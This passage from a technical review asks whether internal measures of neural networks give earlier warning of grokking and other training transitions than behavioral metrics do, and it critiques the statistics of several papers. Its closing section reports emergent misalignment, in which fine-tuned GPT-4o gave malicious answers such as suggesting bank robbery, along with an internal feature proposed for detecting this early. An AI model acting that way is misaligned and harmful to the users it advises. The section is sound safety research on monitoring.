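To calculate the defect, Xu draws two batches of training examples, A and B. From the current weights, one copy of the network takes a gradient step on A and then one on B, ending at $\theta_{AB}$. Another copy takes the steps in the opposite order and ends at $\theta_{BA}$. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two gradients at the starting point and $\eta$ is the step size, the defect is

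$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}.$$

For small steps, the numerator is approximately $\eta^2\lVert H_B g_A - H_A g_B\rVert$, where $H_A$ and $H_B$ contain the second derivatives of the loss on each batch, which describe how the gradient changes as the weights move. If the gradients didn't change with the weights, the order of the steps wouldn't matter and $D$ would be zero. Xu therefore treats the defect as a measure of how curved the loss is.

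But the defect also depends on the size of the gradients. Suppose the loss on each of the two batches is a bowl with constant curvature, and both bowls have their lowest point at the same weights. Halving the distance to that point halves both gradients, which halves the numerator and quarters the denominator, so $D$ doubles. After the network has covered nine tenths of the distance, $D$ is ten times as large, although the curvature has not changed. A network that has just memorized its training examples is in a somewhat similar position, because it is close to a minimum for every batch. With the loss used here, curvature usually falls too once the network becomes confident, which works against the effect. Plotting the gradient sizes beside the defect would show how much of the rise they explain. If they explain most of it, the training loss on a logarithmic scale might contain much of the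 same information.

In the 12 arithmetic runs that grokked, Xu's alarm rule (ten times the early level and at least 20) triggered a mean of 1,117 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. The alarm came first in all 12 runs, and Xu reports a sign test with $p = 2^{-12}$. The test rejects the hypothesis that the alarm is as likely to come after the jump as before it, but an alarm that went off at the first step of every run would give the same p-value.

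Xu then applied the same rule to SCAN and to Dyck, a task in which a small transformer reads a string of 24 brackets and must give the nesting depth at each position. The transformer was trained on only 50 strings and tested on 5,000. In all 15 Dyck runs that grokked, the alarm came 200 to 65,000 steps before the network reached sustained 98% accuracy. In all 11 SCAN runs that both grokked and set off the alarm, it came 800 to 112,000 steps before that point.

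### How much lead depends on the accuracy threshold

Neither paper reports when test loss starts to fall, so these leads are all measured against accuracy. In Xu's plots the defect starts to rise before test accuracy does, so the lead isn't just the time accuracy takes to climb. But test loss could have started to fall even earlier. Previous work doesn't settle whether it did, because test loss falls from the first step in the linear models of Levi and colleagues but stays high for thousands of steps in the transformers of Nanda and colleagues.

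Xu's own figures show that the lead times are sensitive to the choice of behavioral event. For three Dyck runs and three SCAN runs, the later paper also dates grokking to the first step with at least 95% accuracy, while the alarms stay at the same steps.

| Task | Mean lead over sustained 98% | Mean lead over first 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 4,733 steps | 800 steps |
| SCAN | 5,767 steps | 2,033 steps |

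Loosening the accuracy criterion slightly removes 83% of the lead on Dyck and 65% on SCAN. In one Dyck run, the lead drops from 2,700 steps to 400, or two of the 200-step intervals between saved weights. A continuous metric might remove more of the lead, and neither paper rules out that it would remove all of it.

### Why an alarm at 3% of training isn't a forecast

Xu puts particular weight on how the lead grows in slow runs. On SCAN, the fitted relation between the lead and the step $t$ at which the network groks is

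$$\text{lead} = 0.149 \times t^{1.18}.$$

Because the exponent is above 1, the warning time is a larger share of training in slower runs. In the slowest SCAN run, the alarm went off at step 3,000, only 2.6% of the way to grokking at step 115,000. The exponent is 1.13 on Dyck and 1.27 on modular arithmetic.

However, the relation can't hold for long runs. For a run of about 39,000 steps, the formula gives a lead equal to the whole run, and for longer runs it puts the alarm before training begins. For the 115,000-step run, it gives a lead of nearly 140,000 steps, but the actual lead was 112,000.

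We would also expect an exponent above 1 from an alarm that ignores the network. If an alarm goes off at step 1,000 of every run, its lead in a run that groks at step $t$ is $t - 1{,}000$, which is 50% of $t$ when $t$ is 2,000 and 99% when $t$ is 100,000. Fitting the same kind of curve to this fixed alarm on Xu's 11 SCAN runs gives an exponent of 1.21 and explains 98.5% of the variance, compared with 1.18 and 99.0% for the defect. The fixed alarm would also have gone off 1,500 steps before the twelfth run grokked, while the defect alarm never went off in that run. The close fit therefore arises mostly because grokking times vary far more than alarm times.

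Runs within a single setting show that the alarm is little help in predicting when the change will come. Each cell below gives the alarm step, then the step at which accuracy reaches a sustained 98%.

| Task and learning rate | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 → 1,800 | 1,500 → 4,000 | 1,500 → 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 → 2,900 | 200 → 4,400 | 200 → 7,500 |
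| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 → 44,000 | 9,000 → 32,000 | 13,500 → 29,000 |

Two SCAN runs with the same alarm step grokked 12,000 steps apart. In the last row, networks with later alarms grokked earlier. Across all 15 Dyck runs, the grokking step ranged from 1.2 to 44 times the alarm step.

The fitted curve doesn't narrow down when grokking will happen, because its input is the grokking step, which an observer doesn't yet know. For an alarm at step 1,500, solving the SCAN formula for the grokking step gives two answers, about 4,700 and about 29,000. For an alarm at step 3,000 there is no solution, because the latest alarm the formula allows is at about step 2,400. An observer can say that an alarm came at 3% of training only once training has ended.

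### Alarms in runs where nothing follows

In Xu's arithmetic experiments, the defect also rose to more than ten times its early level for the two of the six operations that never grokked. If those runs also passed the floor of 20, the alarm went off in all 18 of the main runs with weight decay, 12 of which grokked. In that case, the alarm didn't help predict which runs would grok, since the 67% rate of grokking among runs with an alarm was the same as the rate among all 18.

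A threshold of 50 times the early level would have prevented alarms for those two operations, since their highest value was 47. But it would also have raised the alarm later in the runs that grokked, and Xu gives no lead time for that threshold. It also wouldn't solve the problem of networks trained without weight decay. Xu reports that on the four operations that normally grok, the defect accelerates comparably in these networks even though they don't generalize.

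Xu acknowledges this in the arithmetic paper, calling the defect a sign that the loss landscape is reorganizing rather than a predictor of grokking. The paper also reports that the defect and two other geometric signals don't distinguish the two groups in advance, even when combined. The later paper makes the stronger claim of "no false positives" because none of the six control runs grokked. But a false positive is an alarm in a run where no change follows, so the relevant count is how many of the six controls set off the alarm.

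The alarm also misses some changes. The arithmetic paper's sweep over six learning rates covers 72 runs on operations that grok, but the fitted curve uses only the 43 grokking runs with a detectable onset. At the highest learning rate, the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60, close to the floor, and the networks grokked after about 200 steps. Lowering the floor would detect the onset in more of these runs but probably cause more false alarms elsewhere.

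### Raising and suppressing the defect

If the defect helped to cause grokking, an alarm based on it might be more likely to carry over to new tasks. Xu tested for this causal role in modular addition by pushing the weights along the direction of the commutator every 50 steps, by 50 to 500 times the size of a normal gradient step. All the networks grokked at about the usual time, near step 3,200, whether the pushes were along the commutator or in random directions.

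Xu also suppressed part of the gradient. An earlier run supplies the 16 directions in which the attention weights moved most. From step 500 on, each update keeps the part of the gradient along those directions, $g_\parallel$, and shrinks the rest, $g_\perp$:

$$g \rightarrow g_\parallel + (1-s)\,g_\perp.$$

With $s = 0.75$, grokking came 600 to 800 steps later. With $s = 1$, none of 12 networks grokked. Keeping 16 random directions also prevented grokking at $s = 1$, which is unsurprising in a network with about 290,000 weights. At intermediate strengths, however, keeping random directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps. Xu concludes that the learned directions are special.

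The random control is weaker than it looks because 16 random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so halving the rest is nearly the same as halving the whole gradient. The optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels that change because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. A better control would keep 16 other directions that contain just as much of the gradient. Removing $g_\perp$ also removes most of what the network could learn from, so the result shows that grokking needs ordinary learning in many directions, whether or not the defect has any role.

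On the other two tasks, Xu found that pushes could speed up grokking. On Dyck, a single push along the commutator direction brought it forward from about step 2,900 to about step 1,500. On SCAN, the same kind of push stopped the network from grokking within its training budget, but with repeated small noise it grokked at about step 8,500. That is only 11% earlier than the quickest of three unmodified runs, which grokked between steps 9,500 and 17,500, though the paper gives the improvement over the quickest run as 32%. In the paper's main SCAN experiment, three unmodified runs at the same learning rate grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200, sooner than the run with noise.

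These experiments are some evidence that disturbing the weights can help a network leave the plateau on Dyck. They have little bearing on lead time, because a measure can predict grokking without causing it, and a cause of grokking could affect the test loss immediately and so give no earlier warning than the loss itself.

### How easily the classes can be separated

Chou and colleagues analyze the activations in a network's last hidden layer using a measure that requires the correct answers but no theory of how the network finds them. They group the inputs by correct answer and project their activations onto random subspaces with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups in half of the projections. A low value means that the groups are far enough apart to remain separable in far fewer dimensions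 than the layer has.

In modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity, the critical dimension fell gradually from early in training. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had already completed 20% to 80% of its total fall on training examples and 5% to 50% on test examples. Chou and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that a grokking network's internal representations barely change until test accuracy jumps.

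The figures for test examples matter more as a warning, since a network can separate its training examples by memorizing them. A fall that is half complete before accuracy changes would be easy to see, but one that is 5% complete might not stand out from the variation between checkpoints. In either case the fall is being compared with accuracy, because Chou and colleagues use the accuracy curves to divide training into stages.

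A behavioral metric might detect part of this early progress. In the earlier example of confident errors, a network whose margins average 3 with a spread of 10 has a mean test loss of 2.7, far worse than the 0.69 of guessing. Dividing all its logits by the constant that minimizes the loss brings it down to about 0.65, slightly better than guessing. This rescaled loss uses only outputs and correct answers, and it would fall as soon as the average margin rose above zero. It can't reveal information in the activations that the readout ignores, so the critical dimension could still change first. Plotting the two together would show whether it does.

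Chou and colleagues also found a case in which the critical dimension rose before test accuracy improved, instead of falling. Earlier researchers had produced grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Before test accuracy rose in this setup, the accuracy of a new linear probe also fell. A monitor set to detect a falling critical dimension would not have responded, but someone waiting for test accuracy to change would still have missed the warning in these two measures. Chou and colleagues regard this as spurious grokking, caused by a badly adjusted readout on top of deteriorating representations. Both the delay and the deterioration disappeared under standard training.

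### When the activations start to form clusters

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a measure that doesn't need the right answers. It comes from a passive probe, which follows the network's activations without affecting training. The probe places $K$ movable points, called prototypes, among the activations and treats each as the center of a round cluster. All the clusters share a precision $\beta$, the inverse of their squared width, which the probe learns during training.

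If all the prototypes sit together at the average activation, nothing pulls them apart as long as the clusters are wide. The curvature of the probe's loss in a direction where the activations have variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$\frac{\beta}{K}\left(1-\beta\sigma^2\right).$$

It turns negative once $\beta$ exceeds $1/\sigma^2$, and the prototypes then start to split. They split first along the direction of greatest variance, so the critical precision $\beta_c$ is one divided by the largest variance. Yang tracks $\log(\beta/\beta_c)$, which crosses zero when the split becomes possible.

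In modular addition, this crossing came between steps 34 and 60 in all 15 runs. Networks in the standard setting grokked at step 8,900 on average, so the crossing led test accuracy by more than 8,000 steps. But it came just as early in the three runs without weight decay, none of which grokked in 50,000 steps. Those runs also ended with a higher ratio than any run that grokked. The similar timing may reflect the probe more than the network, since $\beta$ starts from the same low value and has the same learning rate in every run.

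Yang argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict whether and roughly when a network will grok. Over six levels of weight decay, the average grokking time rose from 8,900 steps at the strongest to about 147,000 at the weakest, close to a power law. But the crossing came at nearly the same step at every level Yang lists, so the prediction comes entirely from the weight decay, which is known before training starts. Yang compares the ratio here with training loss, training accuracy and test accuracy, but not with test loss.

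### A comparison with a continuous metric

Yang does compare the measure with a continuous metric in experiments on DINO, which trains image networks without labels. A student network learns to match a teacher network's outputs on altered versions of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Yang trained a network normally for two epochs on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, then continued training copies of it in different ways. One copy kept the batch size of 256 and another switched to 32.

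After 25 more batches, $\log(\beta/\beta_c)$ was 6.98 for the small batches and 6.48 for the normal ones, a difference of 0.50. The training losses were 6.869 and 6.809, a difference of 0.060, which Yang judges to be within batch-to-batch noise, so here the internal measure distinguished the two batch sizes more clearly than the loss did.

Each condition was run only once, so the result doesn't show how much the ratio would differ between two undisturbed runs. If two such runs often differed by 0.5, the separation would be as uninformative as the difference in loss. Yang also chose the detection thresholds after seeing the results and describes them as heuristic.

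The loss is noisy partly because of how it was measured. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across images, its average over a batch of 32 has a standard error of 0.18. With a separate set of 5,000 images for each network, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 0.02, and 0.060 would be three times that. Scoring both networks on the same images would reduce the noise further. It would be fairer to compare the ratio and the loss on equally large samples.

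Yang reports only the training loss and cluster accuracy, which measures how well groups of similar activations match the image classes. Other output-based scores might have done better than either. One is the entropy of the outputs, which shows whether they are becoming more uniform or more concentrated. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' outputs on the same images, an especially natural choice because the experiment measures how soon two copies of one network become distinguishable.

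In another copy, Yang stopped averaging the teacher's weights and copied the student's instead. The ratio jumped by 1.90 within one batch. The training loss then swung between 6.93 and 0.16. Yang calls the loss uninterpretable, but swings this large would still be easy to notice as a warning.

An early difference in the ratio also doesn't show whether a change will be harmful. When Yang trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a simpler set of photographs, the ratio in two altered runs differed from the normal run's by about 0.5 at epoch 2, eight epochs before their cluster accuracy diverged. One ended at about 25% cluster accuracy, against 55% for the normal run. The other, with batches of 32, ended at about 70%. Its training loss at epoch 2 was still within the noise of the normal run's, so here too the ratio revealed the difference before the loss did. Stopping both altered runs at epoch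 2 would have discarded the best network of the three. Detecting the difference also requires a normal run for comparison.

Yang studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of a few learned features, and scored each feature by how consistently it responded to one part of speech. Features in the top tenth at step 1,000 of 20,000 finished training with an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for those in the bottom tenth and 0.22 for chance. This result held across three seeds and is the paper's best-supported prediction. But it predicts an internal property from an earlier measurement of the same property, so it involves no behavioral change that the measurement could warn of.

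### Rules fixed before the outcome

Choosing a signal is also difficult, because several things change in a network before it groks. In one addition run, Xu found that the gap between the second and third singular values of an attention matrix (the factors by which it stretches its main directions) began to shrink at step 1,400. The two largest values were almost equal by step 1,700, and the defect rose at step 2,000. One value became dominant at step 2,800, 300 steps before accuracy reached 90%. Each of these changes looks like a precursor once the run is finished.

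Tests on SCAN and Dyck ruled out some of these signals. Xu found that on both tasks, one singular value came to dominate only after grokking. The share of the weights' movement that lies along a single direction began to fall before grokking on Dyck, but on SCAN it kept rising through grokking. The defect alarm worked on both tasks with its thresholds unchanged, which counts in its favor, but an alarm that always goes off at step 1,000 would also have worked on SCAN.

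Xu, Yang, and Chou and colleagues calculated their signals' lead times after the runs had finished, but Xu also proposes monitoring live training by computing the defect every 100 to 500 steps, waiting for a sustained tenfold rise, and then expecting generalization within a window given by the power law. To test this procedure prospectively, researchers would have to state that window when they detect the rise, include networks that may never generalize, and record the test loss at the same checkpoints.

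## Language models during pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict words in a large body of text. Studies of pretraining often plot the loss beside an internal measure and an accuracy score from the same run, a comparison that Xu's grokking experiments did not include.

### Syntactic attention and the drop in the loss

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained three copies of BERT, a 12-layer transformer that learns to fill in masked words. Attention heads control how much each position in a text draws on the others, and some of BERT's heads come to link grammatically related words. In "the bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to "ugly" and another may link it to "builds". To score this syntactic attention, the team picked the best head for each grammatical relation and counted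 how often its strongest link joined the right pair of words.

They measured grammatical behavior with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher likelihood. They dated the change in both measures at the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply,

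$$t_{\text{break}} = \arg\max_t\ \left(f(t-\Delta) - 2f(t) + f(t+\Delta)\right),$$

where $f$ is the measure and $\Delta$ a fixed number of steps. Using one rule for both avoids the mismatch in Xu's lead times, which run from the beginning of one rise to the end of another.

The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention spiked as the drop began, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. Grammatical accuracy on BLiMP started to climb only later in the drop. Syntactic attention therefore led grammatical accuracy by at most about 10,000 steps, but had no visible lead over the loss. Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints less often at this stage of training, so they could have missed a short lead in either direction.

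However, the loss averages over all masked words, so a metric of grammar alone would be a fairer comparison for syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues also plotted the grammatical sentence's share of the pair's total probability. This share also rose abruptly, so scoring pairs as right or wrong didn't create the jump. But the share changes little while the model strongly favors the ungrammatical sentence. If the grammatical sentence's log-likelihood goes from 6 below its partner's to 2 below, the gap shrinks by two thirds, but the share rises only from 0.2% to 12%. A plot of the log-likelihood gap might show the change earlier.

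When the attention changed, the likelihood of masked words in short passages jumped and accuracy fell on some of the 67 BLiMP sets. Plotting each set separately would have given a behavioral sign about as early as the internal one, though few people would have taken a fall in accuracy as a sign that the model's grammar was about to improve.

### Training with the attention pattern suppressed

To test whether grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

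$$L = L_{\text{masked words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

The sum runs over grammatically linked pairs of words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight that any head places between them, added up over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ discourages syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
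|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

When a penalty suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, neither syntactic attention nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear onset. Lifting the penalty at different steps shifted the onset of syntactic attention, and BLiMP accuracy consistently rose after it. This is better evidence that the rise in accuracy depends on syntactic attention than the order of events in normal runs is.

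But grammatical ability depends only partly on syntactic attention. Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, so models with syntactic attention suppressed kept 17 of the 24 percentage points that normal models gained. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong, since suppressing it lowered accuracy by seven points. They also acknowledge that the penalty may have affected something else closely tied to syntactic attention.

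The suppressed runs also show that a sudden drop in the loss can falsely signal coming grammatical ability. Their loss turned sharply downwards around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a strategy that relies more on distant words, but no jump in grammatical accuracy followed. The attention score gave no such false alarm, as expected, since the penalty held it down.

The level of syntactic attention is a poor predictor of the finished model's quality. Encouraging it left BLiMP accuracy at 74% and made the loss much worse. Across 25 public BERT models that differ only in their random seed, the level of syntactic attention didn't correlate with either BLiMP accuracy or the loss.

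### Facts learned after a plateau

In *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), the internal change comes during a plateau in a continuous metric. Zucchet and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on invented biographies. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and a program wrote each fact in one of several phrasings. They tested the model on phrasings it hadn't seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorized sentence.

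The plateau is in the attribute loss, the loss on just the words that state an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues compared it with the loss of an ideal model that knows how common each value is but nothing about individuals. That baseline is the entropy of the values,

$$-\sum_v q(v)\log q(v),$$

where $q(v)$ is the share of people with value $v$. For 100 equally common birthplaces, it would be $\log 100 = 4.61$. The model reached the baseline quickly, stayed there for a long time, and only then began to learn facts about individuals. The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Neither a scoring cutoff nor dilution by irrelevant words can explain a plateau in this metric.

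As the plateau went on, the model attended more and more to the person's name when it had to state an attribute. To test whether this affected learning, Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at several stages and trained new models with those patterns imposed. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new models learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because the model first attends to the words that identify the type of attribute.

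Their explanation gives a reason to expect attention to change first. The model stores facts about a person in the layers that process the name. The error signal that corrects those facts has to travel back from the attribute to the name along attention links, so the model learns the facts slowly until those links form. But attention to the name can't improve the answers much while the model has few stored facts to retrieve.

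This is the clearest case in pretraining of an internal measure that changes before a well-chosen continuous metric, although Zucchet and colleagues don't report how many steps earlier it changes. An even finer metric might shorten the lead. If the model had fully learned 1% of the people in the birthplace example, the average loss would have fallen only from 4.61 to 4.56, but a separate loss curve for each person would show the change. Finer metrics matter most in realistic data, where some people appear far more often than others. The length of the plateau then depends on the most frequent people, so the loss on facts about them would be the most useful one to track.

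Another output metric is a model's confidence in its predictions about people absent from the training data, which can be measured without knowing any right answers. Zucchet and colleagues found that models began to make overconfident predictions about these people as soon as they learned facts about individuals, so the metric gave no earlier warning.

The attention measure would be harder to use outside this experiment. Every sentence in the biographies gives the name and the type of attribute before the value, so it is obvious which words the model should attend to. In ordinary text, the useful words vary from fact to fact. The plateau also appeared in recurrent networks, which may have no attention to measure.

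### Induction heads and their parts

Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in 2022. After the sequence A B C A B, an induction head attends back to the first A B and raises the probability of C. According to Barez and colleagues, the heads in Olsson's models formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The in-context learning score (the difference in loss between late and early positions in a passage) improved sharply in the same window, and the small bump in the total loss also occurred then. These dates therefore do not show the internal measure changing before the score, which is a continuous behavioral metric.

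A narrower behavioral metric might even have changed first. Suppose the correct next token in an artificial repeated sequence has a probability of one in 50,000, and a partly formed circuit adds 1 to its logit. Its log-probability would also rise by about 1, which would be easy to see on a few hundred such sequences. But its probability would still be only about one in 18,000, and a score averaged over ordinary text might hardly change.

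The circuit has two parts. A previous-token head gives each position information about the token before it, and an induction head in a later layer uses this information to find the earlier match. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters into five stages. The previous-token heads formed in the third stage, and the induction heads formed in the fourth, when the in-context learning score also improved.

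A monitor of previous-token heads would therefore have given warning about a stage earlier than this score. The model's outputs on repeated sequences needn't have changed in the meantime, because a previous-token head can't complete the pattern alone. Olsson and colleagues also found evidence that the previous-token step limits when the transition happens. When they built that step into the architecture, models with more than one layer made the transition earlier, and one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never do. A previous-token head in an ordinary one-layer model would therefore be a false alarm, because no transition would follow.

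According to Barez and colleagues, Singh and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of early development, in which many heads in controlled settings gradually became induction-like. The heads' contributions were mostly additive, and the sharp change came from their sum. An internal measure would not necessarily detect this development before a behavioral metric did. If each head adds a small amount to the logit of the right token, the log-probability of that token should also rise gradually. By contrast, a previous-token head can go undetected by this metric because its effect depends on a second component that doesn't exist yet.

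### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can monitor previous-token heads only if they know that these heads matter. Hoogland and colleagues found their stages without that knowledge by using the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can vary around their current values without raising the loss. A low coefficient means that many changes to the weights have almost no effect on the loss.

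The formal definition starts from weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient and $c$ and $m$ are constants that also depend on the shape of the loss. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the permitted range is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With loss $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda = 1/4$. Ten independent weights of the first kind have a coefficient of 5, and a weight that never affects the loss adds nothing. The coefficient thus behaves like half a count of the weights that matter, with a smaller contribution from weights in flatter directions.

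Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network. Hoogland and colleagues instead let the weights wander randomly near their current values, with a pull towards low loss, and measured how much the average loss rose:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(w)] - \text{loss}(w^*)\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. They repeated this at successive checkpoints, although a network isn't usually at a minimum during training. They then smoothed the curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it briefly went flat.

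In the language model, the first two stages matched the learning of word pairs and then of common longer phrases. The next two matched the formation of the parts of the induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues found similar divisions with other random seeds, and concluded that most stages coincide with changes in structure or behavior. This is evidence that the coefficient tracks real changes, but not that it changes before behavioral metrics do. It did change during the third stage, before the in-context learning score improved. But it also changes during the other stages, so we can't tell from a change in the coefficient which ability will come next.

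The theory behind the method gives little reason to expect a lead either. In Bayesian statistics, $n$ examples favor, to a good approximation, the solution with the lowest value of

$$n \times \text{loss} + \lambda \log n.$$

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another but a coefficient 10 higher. The simpler solution is favored up to about 117,000 examples, and the more accurate one after that. At the switch, the loss falls and the coefficient rises at the same time. Hoogland and colleagues note that the connection between this process and ordinary training is not yet understood, so the order could differ in practice.

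The stage boundaries would also be hard to use as an alarm. One can confirm that a flat stretch was a pause only after the curve starts to move again, and smoothing uses measurements from both sides of the pause. Barez and colleagues know of no case where anyone has used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

### Abrupt learning inside a smooth loss

Average loss can fall smoothly even when the loss on individual examples drops suddenly, if the drops happen at different times. The obvious behavioral way to look for these drops is to plot the loss separately for each example. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) compared this approach with an internal method in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They trained a three-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers, recorded the loss on each of 5,000 output digits, and grouped digits whose loss curves had similar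 shapes. The groups mostly matched the digit's position in the answer, but none consisted mainly of digits that needed a carry.

Their own method, POLCA, divides each change in a digit's loss among the directions in which the weights moved. Between two checkpoints, the part due to a direction $b$ is approximately

$$\left\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\right\rangle\left\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\right\rangle,$$

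where the first factor is the slope of the loss on example $x$ along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved that way. (The full method adds a small correction for curvature.) Because it needs weights and gradients, POLCA is an internal measure, even though it describes the loss on individual examples. Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped the resulting curves separately for each direction.

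| What the groups are based on | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a late break |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss on each digit | 52% | 0% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with directions of high curvature | 97% | 36% |

A late break is one after step 1,000, by which time the average loss had levelled off. These results suggest that the internal method detects events that even the loss on single digits misses. It isn't just that the grouping failed: when Kangaslahti and colleagues separated the loss curves by whether a digit needed a carry, the curves were still hard to tell apart. (In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, by contrast, the loss on sums with a carry did lag behind.)

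But the comparison gives POLCA an advantage. The dating rule, adapted from the one for BLiMP, keeps only the sharpest bend in each curve. If a digit's loss falls steeply at the start and then has a smaller drop at step 2,000, the rule dates only the first drop, so a result of 0% doesn't rule out later changes. POLCA also produced a separate set of groups for each of up to 50 directions, so it had many more chances to find a group made up almost entirely of carries.

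The loss can drop along one direction without changing the model's answers. For example, movement along one direction might lower the loss on a digit by 0.30 while movement along the others raises it by 0.28. POLCA would show a breakthrough even though the total loss fell by only 0.02. Such a breakthrough can reveal how a model learned something, but it is a warning only if a change in behavior follows. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't compare the timing of their breakthroughs with later changes in behavior.

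The method is also retrospective, because it chooses its directions from checkpoints throughout the run and discards those along which the average loss had risen by the end. Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied it to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where it found groups such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Groups based on the loss alone showed abrupt changes only very early in training. The result is similar to the one for addition but has the same problems as a test of lead time.

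### Sudden changes in generated text

Researchers can also look for transitions in the text a model writes. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. The average length of correct words jumped from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of distinct incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. They place the transition at epochs 230 to 250 and report that the training and validation losses stayed smooth.

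Hong and Hong describe their statistics as internal measures, but all of them come from generated text, so they are behavioral metrics by the definitions used here. They didn't time anything inside the network. The timing of the transition is also uncertain, because they describe epoch 300 as approaching it in one place and epoch 350 as matching it in another.

Hong and Hong's main evidence is a measure of how evenly words are spread through the text. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio is 1 for events that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model of rare random events. During training, the ratio fell from about 1 to well below 1 for correct words and did the reverse for incorrect ones. Hong and Hong interpret this change as a reorganization of how the model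 forms words.

Simple counting produces the same swap. If each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window has mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$. The ratio is then $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones:

| Share of correct words | Ratio for correct words | Ratio for incorrect words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
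| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The order of the ratios would reverse in any model whose spelling improved, even gradually. A second statistic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Poisson distribution, also depends on the share of correct words. The two measures therefore provide less independent evidence for a sudden transition than Hong and Hong suggest.

The jump in word length could come from how Hong and Hong generated text, which by default was to choose the most probable next character. A small rise in the probability of "o" after "y" can then make the model switch from "y" to "yo" everywhere at once. In their data, "yo" appeared briefly before "you" took over. The log-probability of each letter, given the correct letters before it, would show when the model began to learn the word, and it probably started to rise before the generated text changed.

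## Fine-tuned models that turn broadly misaligned

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Researchers usually measure broad misalignment by counting the bad answers in a sample, and this count can stay at zero while the model is already changing. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues made the best-known claim that an internal measure gives earlier warning, in the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that rises when only 5% of the fine-tuning data is bad, although the model still scores 0% on their misalignment test.

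### Bad advice in one field

Wang and colleagues first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer in any one field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

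The same thing happened in GPT-4o models without safety training. It also happened in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, when training rewarded it for bad answers instead of giving it examples to copy.

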